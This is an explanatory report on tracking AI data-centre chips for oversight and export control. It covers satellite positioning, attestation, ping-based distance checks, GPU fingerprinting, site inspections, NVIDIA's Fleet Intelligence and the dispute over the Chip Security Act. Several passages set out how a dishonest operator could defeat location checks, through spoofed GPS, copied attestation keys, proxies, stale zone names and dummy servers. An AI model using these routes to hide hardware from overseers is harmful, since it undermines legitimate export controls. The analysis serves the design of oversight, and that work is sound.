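# Tracking and Location Data from Computing Devices as a Means of AI Oversight

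## What can a computing device report about its place and its activity?

Most computing devices keep some record of where they are and what they are doing. A phone works out its position from satellite signals, and a server in a data centre logs its temperature and power draw. Engineers call such measurements telemetry when a device automatically sends them to someone else. Companies have long collected telemetry for purposes such as finding lost equipment or detecting that a part is about to fail. Some researchers and governments now want to use it to oversee artificial intelligence.

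Researchers who study location tracking for AI oversight focus on AI chips, the data-centre processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which developers train and run large AI models. The United States and its allies restrict the export of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware is promising to monitor because a chip is a physical object that sits in one place, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. The paper also cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

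An overseer is anyone who uses tracking data to check an AI system or the people behind it, such as a regulator, chip maker, employer or auditor. How much an overseer can learn from the data depends on what they are trying to watch.

### The hardware, the AI system and the operator

A cloud company might own and maintain a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips in a data hall near Dublin, while a laboratory in Toronto rents it over the internet to run a language model. Both companies are operators, the cloud company of the hardware and the laboratory of the AI system.

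Suppose a laboratory in Toronto runs a language model on a rented server in Dublin. A location fix (a set of coordinates with a time attached) identifies only the server's position. The laboratory can copy the model to a second data centre, or split it across several, without changing the Dublin coordinates. The coordinates also do not show that the people giving the instructions are in Toronto. An overseer needs other records, such as the rental contract or the account logins, to link the server to the laboratory, and evidence of what software is running to link it to the model.

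### How a device finds its position

Satellite positioning is the most familiar method. GPS, the American system, has over thirty satellites at an altitude of about 20,200 km, according to UCGIS, a consortium of universities that teach geographic information science. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and the receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival. Multiplying the difference by the speed of light gives the distance to that satellite. DXOMARK's *GPS on smartphones* gives four satellites as the minimum for a fix, and the reason is a matter of counting unknowns. The receiver has to find three coordinates (x, y, z), and its own cheap clock is wrong by some unknown amount b. For a satellite at a known position (X, Y, Z), with c for the speed of light:

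c × (arrival time − sending time) = √((x − X)² + (y − Y)² + (z − Z)²) + c × b

Each satellite supplies one equation of this form, so four satellites are enough to solve for the four unknowns. The timing has to be very accurate, because light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, and an uncorrected error of one microsecond puts a distance out by the same amount.

A smartphone under open sky is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. Receivers that use two frequencies or correction services can be accurate to a few centimetres. Buildings, bridges and trees reduce accuracy by blocking the signal or reflecting it so that it arrives late.

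Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, mostly because the signal is weak. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Accuracy of GPS data* gives its strength as roughly −125 to −130 dBm at ground level under open sky, which is less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. A signal that weak is hard to pick up in a data hall full of steel cabinets. Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that satellite signals do not reach the inside of a metal cage in a data centre, and that people can jam or fake them elsewhere. The cloud company could run a cable from a roof antenna to the Dublin server, but the coordinates would be those of the antenna, and an overseer would have to trust that the cable ends at the right machine.

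A device with a mobile radio can also estimate its location by timing signals from a mast or noting which mast it is using. The result is usually much coarser than a satellite fix, since knowing the mast alone only places the device somewhere inside the mast's coverage area, which can span a few streets in a city or many kilometres in the countryside.

In Wi-Fi positioning, a device lists the wireless networks it detects and looks them up on a map of known hotspots. A hotspot reaches only some tens of metres indoors, so a good match can identify the building, though an outdated map can lead to the wrong one. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, describes the hotspot database that Google built several years ago as "now quite obsolete". He adds that radio positioning would use power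 and require a great deal of software, and that people who wanted to keep a device running could easily defeat it.

Even without a radio, the Dublin server has an internet address, which its network provider assigns. Commercial databases match blocks of addresses to places. They identify the country more reliably than the city, and they cannot identify the room. They can also give the wrong country if the operator routes the server's traffic through a relay abroad. O'Gara and colleagues treat address data only as a supplementary check.

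Finally, somebody can enter the location by hand, which is how companies usually record a server's location in their inventory. A typed entry can be more precise than any satellite fix. Richardson proposes standard fields for the data centre, floor, room, hallway, cabinet and the machine's slot in the cabinet, counted from the bottom. But even a precise entry can be wrong from the start, or go out of date when somebody moves the machine.

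For some purposes, it may be enough to know a machine's position relative to others. In the same Semiconductor Engineering article, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a technique in which neighbouring machines regularly signal to one another. If someone takes one machine away, the others stop receiving its signals. The method shows that the machines are still together but not where they are, so it would not detect the theft of the whole group.

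### What a server reports about its activity

Activity telemetry gives much more information than location data. For a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA lists power use, temperature, how busy the chip is, how fast it is moving data to and from memory, and the state of the links between chips. It also lists memory errors and the versions of the driver and firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). If one of the eight chips in Dublin runs hotter than the others at the same load, its cooling may be failing. If all eight run at nearly full power for a month, they are doing heavy work, but the power readings do not identify the customer or the model.

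The data normally goes to the operator of the hardware, here the cloud company, whose staff need it to keep the server working. The chip maker may also hold a copy. With NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for instance, a small program on the server streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the customer views them. Regulators do not normally receive the data.

The route the data take also affects how far an overseer can rely on them. Monitoring software of this kind runs on a machine that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could switch it off or try to alter its output. O'Gara and colleagues think existing management software may be the easiest way to check how chips are connected when the operator is friendly, but they are unsure whether anyone could mandate it without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it.

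### Attestation

Attestation is meant to reduce reliance on the operator. The device signs a statement of its identity and firmware with a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read, and a program called the verifier checks the statement. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, followed this process on a server with eight H100 chips by intercepting the messages between the software and one chip.

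1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to a genuine NVIDIA device. Each time the chip starts, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses for signing reports. A measurement here is a hash, a short number computed from a piece of code that changes if anyone alters the code.
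2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates leading from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It checks each signature and looks up whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. For the root it uses its own stored copy, so that a corrupted driver cannot slip in a false one.
3. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The chip has to include this number in its signed report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same generation of chips. An operator therefore cannot record a good report and play it back later.
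4. The chip returns the report. It contains 64 measurement records, along with data that identify the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks that they too carry a valid signature, and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state and fails. If everything matches, it passes.

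A pass is good evidence that a genuine chip holding that key produced the report after the verifier sent the nonce, and that the measured firmware matches a version NVIDIA approves. The evidence depends heavily on NVIDIA, which supplies the key, the root certificate, the revocation service and the reference values. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) general description of attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises either the device's protections or the factory process for installing keys can forge the evidence. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the design because much of it is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what each part of the chip does from patents and intercepted traffic.

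The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed values may be old. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that takes measurements at startup and stores them until it has a network connection. Old firmware measurements are often harmless because, as IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) points out, they would normally change only when somebody updates the software.

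A server can move without any change to its firmware, and the standard attestation process for NVIDIA's chips does not check where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in the protected virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. Current attestation certifies what code is running there but not the machine's location. If someone moved the Dublin server to another country overnight and plugged it in there, it could pass all of the above steps the next morning.

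Adding coordinates to the signed report would not fix this by itself, because a signature protects the coordinates from later changes but does not make them correct. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a standard format for such reports, already includes fields for latitude and longitude. It also allows the position to be minutes or hours old, or older, and has fields for stating its age. A device could therefore take a fix in Dublin and sign it somewhere else. If its receiver picked up fake satellite signals, the device would sign false coordinates, and the signature would still be valid.

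### Four strengths of evidence

The sources of information about the Dublin server differ in who would have to cheat to make a false answer look true, and in how much work that would take. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence of location | The Dublin server | What a false answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the operator | The cloud company enters the hall and cabinet in a form | A false entry |
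| Reported by the device | The server sends coordinates from its roof antenna | Altered software, a misplaced antenna or a fake satellite signal |
| Measured from outside | A trusted computer elsewhere times the server's replies | Interference with the network or the timing computer, or a copy of the chip's key in another device |
| Seen by an inspector | A visitor finds the server and reads its serial number | Deceiving or corrupting the visitor |

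This order is a judgement, and no standard prescribes it. Richardson accepts satellite fixes, signals from masts, timing over fibre and a visit by a human auditor as possible evidence of location, and lets the verifier decide which to trust.

The order can also change with time. Richardson suggests that a satellite result from a smartphone might stay valid for seconds and a human audit of a data centre for months. If an inspector saw the Dublin server in March, the cloud company could have sold it by June, and a weaker but current report might then be worth more. If the inspector recorded the chip's public key in March, an overseer can use attestation in June to check that the same chip is responding. Confirming that the chip is still in the same hall takes a new visit or a measurement from outside.

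A visitor to the data hall can see that a server is there and that its fans are running, but not what its chips are computing. A meter on the power cable would measure how hard the server is working without any help from its software. For finer detail, such as the load on each chip or the firmware version, the overseer has to rely on what the device itself reports.

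## How can an outsider check where an AI chip is?

An overseer who cannot visit a data hall can still test how far away a chip is by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Researchers call this delay-based verification, or ping-based verification, after the short test message known as a ping. Brass and Aarne (2024) recommended it for catching diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Later proposals build on their study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

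### Why satellite positioning is a poor fit

Brass and Aarne put the error of satellite positioning at about 3 to 100 metres, compared with 50 to 500 metres for methods that use phone masts or Wi-Fi, and 10 to 1,000 km for timing over the internet. But satellite positioning works badly indoors, and Brass and Aarne say that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake a GPS signal.

They think self-reported positions are probably good enough for an operator who is very worried about being caught, such as an international company under close supervision. They do not think so for an operator with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat, such as a smuggler.

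Enforcing export rules also requires less precision than a satellite fix provides. Most of the rules depend on which country a chip is in, so an error of 100 km often does not matter. Brass and Aarne therefore separate the general problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world, which they consider unsolved, from the narrower problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. They think chip makers should probably add a solution to the narrower problem as soon as possible.

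Satellites could still help near borders. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline that builds on the study of the same name, suggests adding signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. These signals carry a digital signature that makes them harder to fake. Chip owners would have to install antennas to receive them.

### Timing a reply

To check a company's claim that a chip is in, say, a data centre in Singapore, an overseer needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. The unsigned outline proposes renting them from cloud companies and placing more of them where many chips legally go and near the borders of restricted countries.

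The overseer has to know where the landmarks really are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a timing test of a cloud company's claim about where a rented GPU was. Of the 169 probes that responded, one gave a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its registered location far away. The paper attributes this to a mistake in the registered location. Its method finds the position that agrees with the most probes, so it discards the bad reading.

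Next, the operator has to let the messages through, because company firewalls normally block pings from outside. The chip then identifies itself with its attestation key. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor does it. According to the outline, this processor should pass on only messages that the GPU has signed, because if it could sign them itself, the GPU could be somewhere else.

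The landmark sends the chip a nonce, as in ordinary attestation, and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Because the landmark does the timing, the overseer does not have to trust the chip's clock.

Let d be the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip, v the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, and T the round-trip time. The signal covers at least d on the way out and at least d on the way back, so:

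2d ≤ v × T

d ≤ v × T / 2

This holds even if the reply takes a different and slower route. T also includes the time the chip spends signing, which can only loosen the limit. If the signal travels at 200 km per millisecond, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit.

The result depends on the speed the overseer assumes. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Internet traffic is slower on average because cables take detours and data wait in queues. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites an approximate speed of four-ninths that of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond.

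| Assumed speed | Distance for a 4 ms reply | Distance for a 25 ms reply |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 600 km | 3,750 km |
| Light in fibre | 400 km | 2,500 km |
| Typical internet traffic | 267 km | 1,667 km |

Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 1,950 km from Singapore, and the nearest part of the Chinese mainland is about 2,200 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, a 4 ms reply rules out both places by a wide margin, but a 25 ms reply is too slow to rule out either.

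A 25 ms reply does not rule out Hainan, because a chip there with an unusually direct cable could reply in about 20 ms. The last row of the table suggests otherwise, but it is an estimate based on ordinary traffic. Only the vacuum speed gives a limit that holds for every route. The fibre figure is also a firm limit if the whole route is fibre, but satellite and microwave links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed.

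The unsigned outline proposes a compromise. Landmarks at known distances from one another regularly exchange pings and use the results to draw a curve of distance against delay that lies above about 95% of the measured pairs. This gives a tighter bound than the physical limit but is wrong for roughly one pair in twenty. Brass and Aarne warn that an operator with private fibre, which avoids the usual congestion and detours, could return replies faster than a curve drawn from ordinary traffic allows for. That could defeat the curve, though the signal still could not travel faster than light does in fibre.

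Delays on the route, such as waiting behind other traffic, can only lengthen a reply time, so each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the shortest time. One authentic reply in 4 ms shows that the chip's key is within 600 km, but even a hundred replies of 25 ms each would not show that it is further away, because all of them could have been delayed.

In their outline, Brass and Aarne would also compare results over hours or days before flagging a chip. A chip that has replied in 4 ms for months and now takes 12 ms may have moved, or the data centre may have changed its network connection. They treat such a change as a reason to investigate.

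Finally, the overseer combines measurements from several landmarks. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The 4 ms reply to Singapore leaves Kuala Lumpur possible, since the two cities are only about 315 km apart. Suppose a second landmark, in Jakarta, gets a reply in 10 ms. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 1,000 km of Jakarta, which rules out Kuala Lumpur, nearly 1,200 km away. At the vacuum speed, the limit is 1,500 km, so Kuala Lumpur remains possible.

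Places on either side of a border are much harder to tell apart. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. 20 km of fibre adds only 0.2 ms to the round trip, which ordinary network variation can easily hide.

### What a dishonest operator can change

An operator can always make a chip reply more slowly by holding back the answer or sending it through a relay, which enlarges the circle of places where the chip could be. An operator in Singapore could therefore prevent an overseer from ruling out Hainan, but an operator in Hainan could not use delay to make a chip appear to be in Singapore.

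Honest operators have a reason to reply quickly, because a fast reply clears them of suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues describe location verification as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a reply so slow that the chip could be almost anywhere on Earth would itself look suspicious.

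The timing shows where the attestation key is, and the overseer infers the chip's location from that. If someone copied the key to a device in Singapore, that device could reply in 4 ms while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove from the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident. They note that NVIDIA did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, and that specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key.

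An alternative proposal is to recognise the chip by small differences that arise during manufacture. A program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint also depends on a random starting number, called a seed, which is given to the program. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send one of the unused seeds, check that the fingerprint matches the record, and time the reply.

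Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

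This result is promising for identification, but the experiment did not test location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which an overseer would have to subtract from the round-trip time to find the travel time. A 1% variation in running time would create an uncertainty of 29 ms, or 2,900 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator who found a way to run the program faster could use the time saved to hide a greater distance.

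Recording the fingerprints could also take a long time, because each seed can be used for only one check. A maker would need almost 12 hours of computing per chip to record enough fingerprints for five years of daily checks, with eight runs per seed. Tee and Happel say the method needs further work, including tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and after transport, and tests of whether attackers can imitate a fingerprint.

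### How well timing has worked in practice

The most detailed test of accuracy predates the interest in AI chips. Abdou and colleagues wanted to check where ordinary internet users claimed to be, for purposes such as online gambling and voting. Their system chooses three trusted servers that form a triangle around the claimed position, estimates the delays between the servers and the user's computer and among the servers themselves, and treats these delays as distances. The user's position forms a triangle with each pair of servers. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the original triangle if the user is inside it, and to more if the user is outside. The system repeats the measurement many times and accepts the claim if enough rounds pass.

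They tested it on PlanetLab, a network of research computers, using machines in the United States and Canada. The system rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) from machines more than 200 km from their claimed locations. The smallest area it could verify was the size of a circle with a radius of about 400 km. That would often be enough to tell one large country from another, but it is too coarse to confirm that a chip is in Singapore.

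Results from North America may not carry over to the places where smuggling is most likely. According to the unsigned outline, providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic abroad and back, which lengthens the delay. The outline also cites better results with more landmarks, with accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks and similar accuracy in the United States using 450. By its account, accuracy still needs testing in the countries where owners may keep the chips.

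Brass and Aarne use Japan and China as a case study, with real ping data from the company WonderNetwork, to illustrate how a regulator could test an owner's claim about where a chip is. The geography helps because Tokyo and Shanghai are about 1,760 km apart. A signal through straight fibre would need nearly 18 ms for the round trip, so a chip that answered a Tokyo landmark in 5 ms could not be in Shanghai. These ping data measure only how long messages take, so they cannot show whether an AI chip would identify itself securely.

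Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA H100 chips that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. Overseers might therefore be able to rent landmark servers rather than build them. The report is evidence that H100s can take part in this kind of check, but it doesn't show how accurately the check located them. It does not name the team or give any measured delays, distances or error rates.

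NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service also uses timing. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, the software estimates which country a customer's chips are in, partly from how long it takes to reach servers that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is far more than any of the experiments above covered. It shows that the software runs at scale for customers who agree to install it, but not how many moved chips it would catch.

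### Inspections and signed declarations

Timing can locate a chip only while the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An inspector can instead open a crate and read the serial numbers inside.

| Check | Cost | Frequency | What it can catch | What it can miss |
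|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's signed declaration | Low for the overseer | As often as the rules require | Poor records, or claims that contradict other evidence | A consistent lie |
| Visit to the site | High | Occasional | Missing chips, including ones that were never plugged in | A move after the visit |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | More often than visits | Empty slots and wrong serial numbers | Staged or AI-generated video |
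| Delay-based check | Low once landmarks exist | Daily or more | A working chip too far away to reply in time | Chips in storage, and copied keys |

An inspector visiting a site can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips but 1% are missing. An inspector who checks 100 positions at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one gap, and checking 300 raises the chance to about 95%. This works only if the operator can neither predict which positions the inspector will pick nor bring in chips from elsewhere for the day.

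The larger expense is sending trained people to many sites in many countries. Avellar considers visits effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar suggests that exporters or independent auditors accredited by the agency could do some of the checks. NVIDIA has said that it will check customers' sites after delivery, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed its procedures or any penalties.

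A signed declaration is weak evidence of where chips are, but it can still be useful if an inspector later finds them missing, because the operator then has to explain a specific false statement rather than a gap in the records.

Estimates of the cost of timing differ. Brass and Aarne thought that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten landmarks for four years, so Brass and Aarne's figure seems realistic only for a small network around a few destinations, or for one that rents cheaper servers. Even so, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timing was the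 cheapest of the options before Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

An overseer can also combine the methods. Avellar suggests timing all the chips routinely and ordering a video tour or a visit when a result looks wrong. This saves inspectors' time, but some random visits would still be needed because a copied key would produce results that look normal.

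### The dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chip makers to be able to check where their export-controlled chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA had privately taken a different view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. He said that when technical measures came up in discussions, NVIDIA's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to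 confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a conflicting report from the news site Semafor, in which former congressional staff said NVIDIA told them in 2025 that locating chips was impossible without entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fake. That account is also second-hand. If both are accurate, NVIDIA gave different answers to different people or changed its position.

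NVIDIA's public record is better evidence than either. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that the company had acknowledged it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including a chip's location. NVIDIA then built Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the system. This makes it hard to argue that country-level location is infeasible in general. Google may have done something similar even earlier. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report in which two sources said Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft.

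The objection also depends on which methods the bill would accept. As Newsroom America describes the draft, a chip maker could comply through facility inspections, company statements or timed signals. Companies already know how to do the first two, even if timed signals are difficult.

Location tracking is arguably untested against operators who want to hide a chip's move. Google controls the data centres where it reportedly tracks its chips, and NVIDIA relies on customers to install its software. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that its tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

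Trade associations have asked for proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because no one can test a system at global scale without deploying it. A smaller trial could avoid the problem. A chip maker could place a few hundred chips in several countries, hire a team to move some of them and try to hide the moves, and publish how many moves the landmarks detected and how many honest operators they wrongly flagged. None of the results above comes from such a trial.

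Critics and supporters also disagree about how long companies would need. The version of the bill that Transformer described in 2025 gave them 180 days. Critics replied that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters expect a software update to be enough, since the key is already on the chip, and IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months. The critics' figure would apply if lawmakers wanted the system to withstand someone who had the chip and a laboratory, because stronger physical protection for the key would probably require new hardware.

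## Who tracks AI chips today, and what must owners report?

Smugglers often obtain AI chips through a sale that looks legal. NVIDIA designs the chips, other manufacturers build them into servers, and a server can change hands several times before anyone uses it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He said the chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. NVIDIA may never have dealt with the company that ships a server to China, so its sales records may not show where the server went.

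### How diverted chips get past checks

US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Outside investigators have documented much less. C4ADS, a non-profit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs moving along trade routes in the region. Some purchases went through research initiatives and others through shell companies. The authorities could still be right, since successful smugglers leave few records, but their estimate must rest mostly on other evidence.

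The largest alleged scheme involves servers made by Super Micro. In 2026, US prosecutors accused people associated with the company of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of servers with NVIDIA chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy servers, and that the real machines were sent on after inspections.

If the allegations are true, an empty case can fool an inspector who only counts machines. Asking each machine for a signed attestation report would expose a dummy, which has no chip with a key to sign the report. But the inspector would have to power up the servers, which is slow if they are still in their boxes.

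Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also placed trackers in some shipments of AI chips. A tracker with its own battery and radio can work while the chips have no power, unlike a timing check or monitoring software. However, it reports its own position rather than the chips', so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind or put it in another crate. Investigators also have to decide in advance which shipments to track.

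### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is meant to track chips after customers have installed them. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to NVIDIA. The service is free to owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and to the tenants who rent them.

Besides the GPU readings that engineers use to find failing parts, the agent collects data on the server's processor, memory, disk and network use, its drivers, and its containers, the packages in which operators often run software (NVIDIA, 2026). It can also read an identification number for the machine and details of its network connections. In one of NVIDIA's example configurations, the agent collects data every two minutes and updates the inventory every five. Customers can change these intervals and leave out some types of data.

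On newer chips, the service also runs an attestation check once a day or whenever the customer asks. NVIDIA supports this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. If the cloud company in Dublin installed the agent on its server with eight H100s, the service could show how hard each chip was working, but it would not have a signed report showing that the chips were genuine and had approved firmware. H100s can produce signed reports for other verifiers, so the limitation is in the service. This limitation matters for export control because the GPUs that C4ADS traced included H100s and the even older A100s.

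NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains how customers can download their inventory from NVIDIA's online portal as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program. The file is convenient for an audit, but customers can edit it before handing it over. An auditor would do better to look at the portal directly or get the records from NVIDIA.

Accounts differ on who would use the data in an audit. NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers use to verify their products for the Bureau of Industry and Security, while TechRadar describes it as a way for NVIDIA to do the verifying. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, even though the service runs on NVIDIA's systems.

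The agent only reads data. NVIDIA states that the agent does not change the server's configuration, so it cannot disable a chip found in the wrong country. It also cannot report on a server that has no power or does not have the agent installed. Customers can stop the agent with one command, and NVIDIA's *Usage* gives another that removes the server's enrolment and ends its reports to the service.

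### Where its location data come from

Press reports and NVIDIA's documentation differ on how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. Tom's Hardware describes software that estimates a chip's location from telemetry and network delays, and Reuters gave a similar account. The documentation describes a simpler method, in which the customer enters the location.

An operator enrolling a server can enter the name of a "compute zone", NVIDIA's term for a region or data centre. The agent stores the name and passes it to the service. If the operator enters no name, the server appears as "Unassigned", according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*. Users can edit a compute zone's GPS coordinates in the service, according to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*. These coordinates do not have to come from a satellite receiver.

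Suppose the cloud company enrols its server in a zone called Dublin and then moves it to another country. According to NVIDIA's instructions, the agent keeps the stored zone name unless someone enters a new one, even if the operator re-enrols the server. The server could therefore still appear under Dublin. Its temperature and power readings would be real, and a Blackwell server would still pass attestation, which does not check location.

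NVIDIA could compare the customer's entry with the internet address the data come from. But the agent's settings let an operator send the data through a proxy (a relay), and the data would then arrive from the proxy's address. Many companies use proxies for ordinary security reasons, so an unexpected address would not prove that a server had moved.

None of these documents mentions measuring delays. The agent is open source, and the component list NVIDIA published in March 2026 has entries for attestation, enrolment and exporting data but none for location. A timing check is still possible, because the agent builds on GPUd, another open-source monitoring program, which could contain one, and NVIDIA could also measure delays from its own servers.

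The reliability of the location check would depend heavily on which computer did the timing. When a landmark server times a signed reply, the operator can make the chip seem further away but not closer. If the agent timed its own messages to NVIDIA's servers, a dishonest operator could alter the agent to report any delay.

The location described in NVIDIA's documentation is therefore one the customer declares. A second check may exist, but an overseer who doesn't know how it works should not treat a place name in Fleet Intelligence as a measured location.

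### From an option to a condition of sale

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced software that can track the location of its AI GPUs, as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The company said its GPUs do not have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers. The software became generally available in May 2026.

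In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a legitimate company has a strong reason to enrol, but a smuggler's shell company could buy its servers elsewhere. NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

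On 30 November, NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI, rather than offering a full range of computing services. In the announcement, NVIDIA did not give a starting date or say whether the requirement applies to chips these companies already own. The requirement also leaves out other foreign buyers, such as universities and companies that run their own servers. Research initiatives were one of the routes that C4ADS identified.

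The figure of more than 100,000 GPUs repeated in news reports comes from the same announcement, which does not break it down by country or chip generation, or say how many of the chips have passed attestation. For comparison, NVIDIA describes its own DGX Cloud fleet as hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Most of the 100,000 presumably belong to customers who chose to install the software, and those customers are the least likely to be hiding anything.

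Some honest sellers would accept the tool in return for access to chips. International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells NVIDIA hardware, has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. He was less happy with the new US export rules as a whole. He feared they would delay customers who had already passed background checks and could end up "vilifying an entire region".

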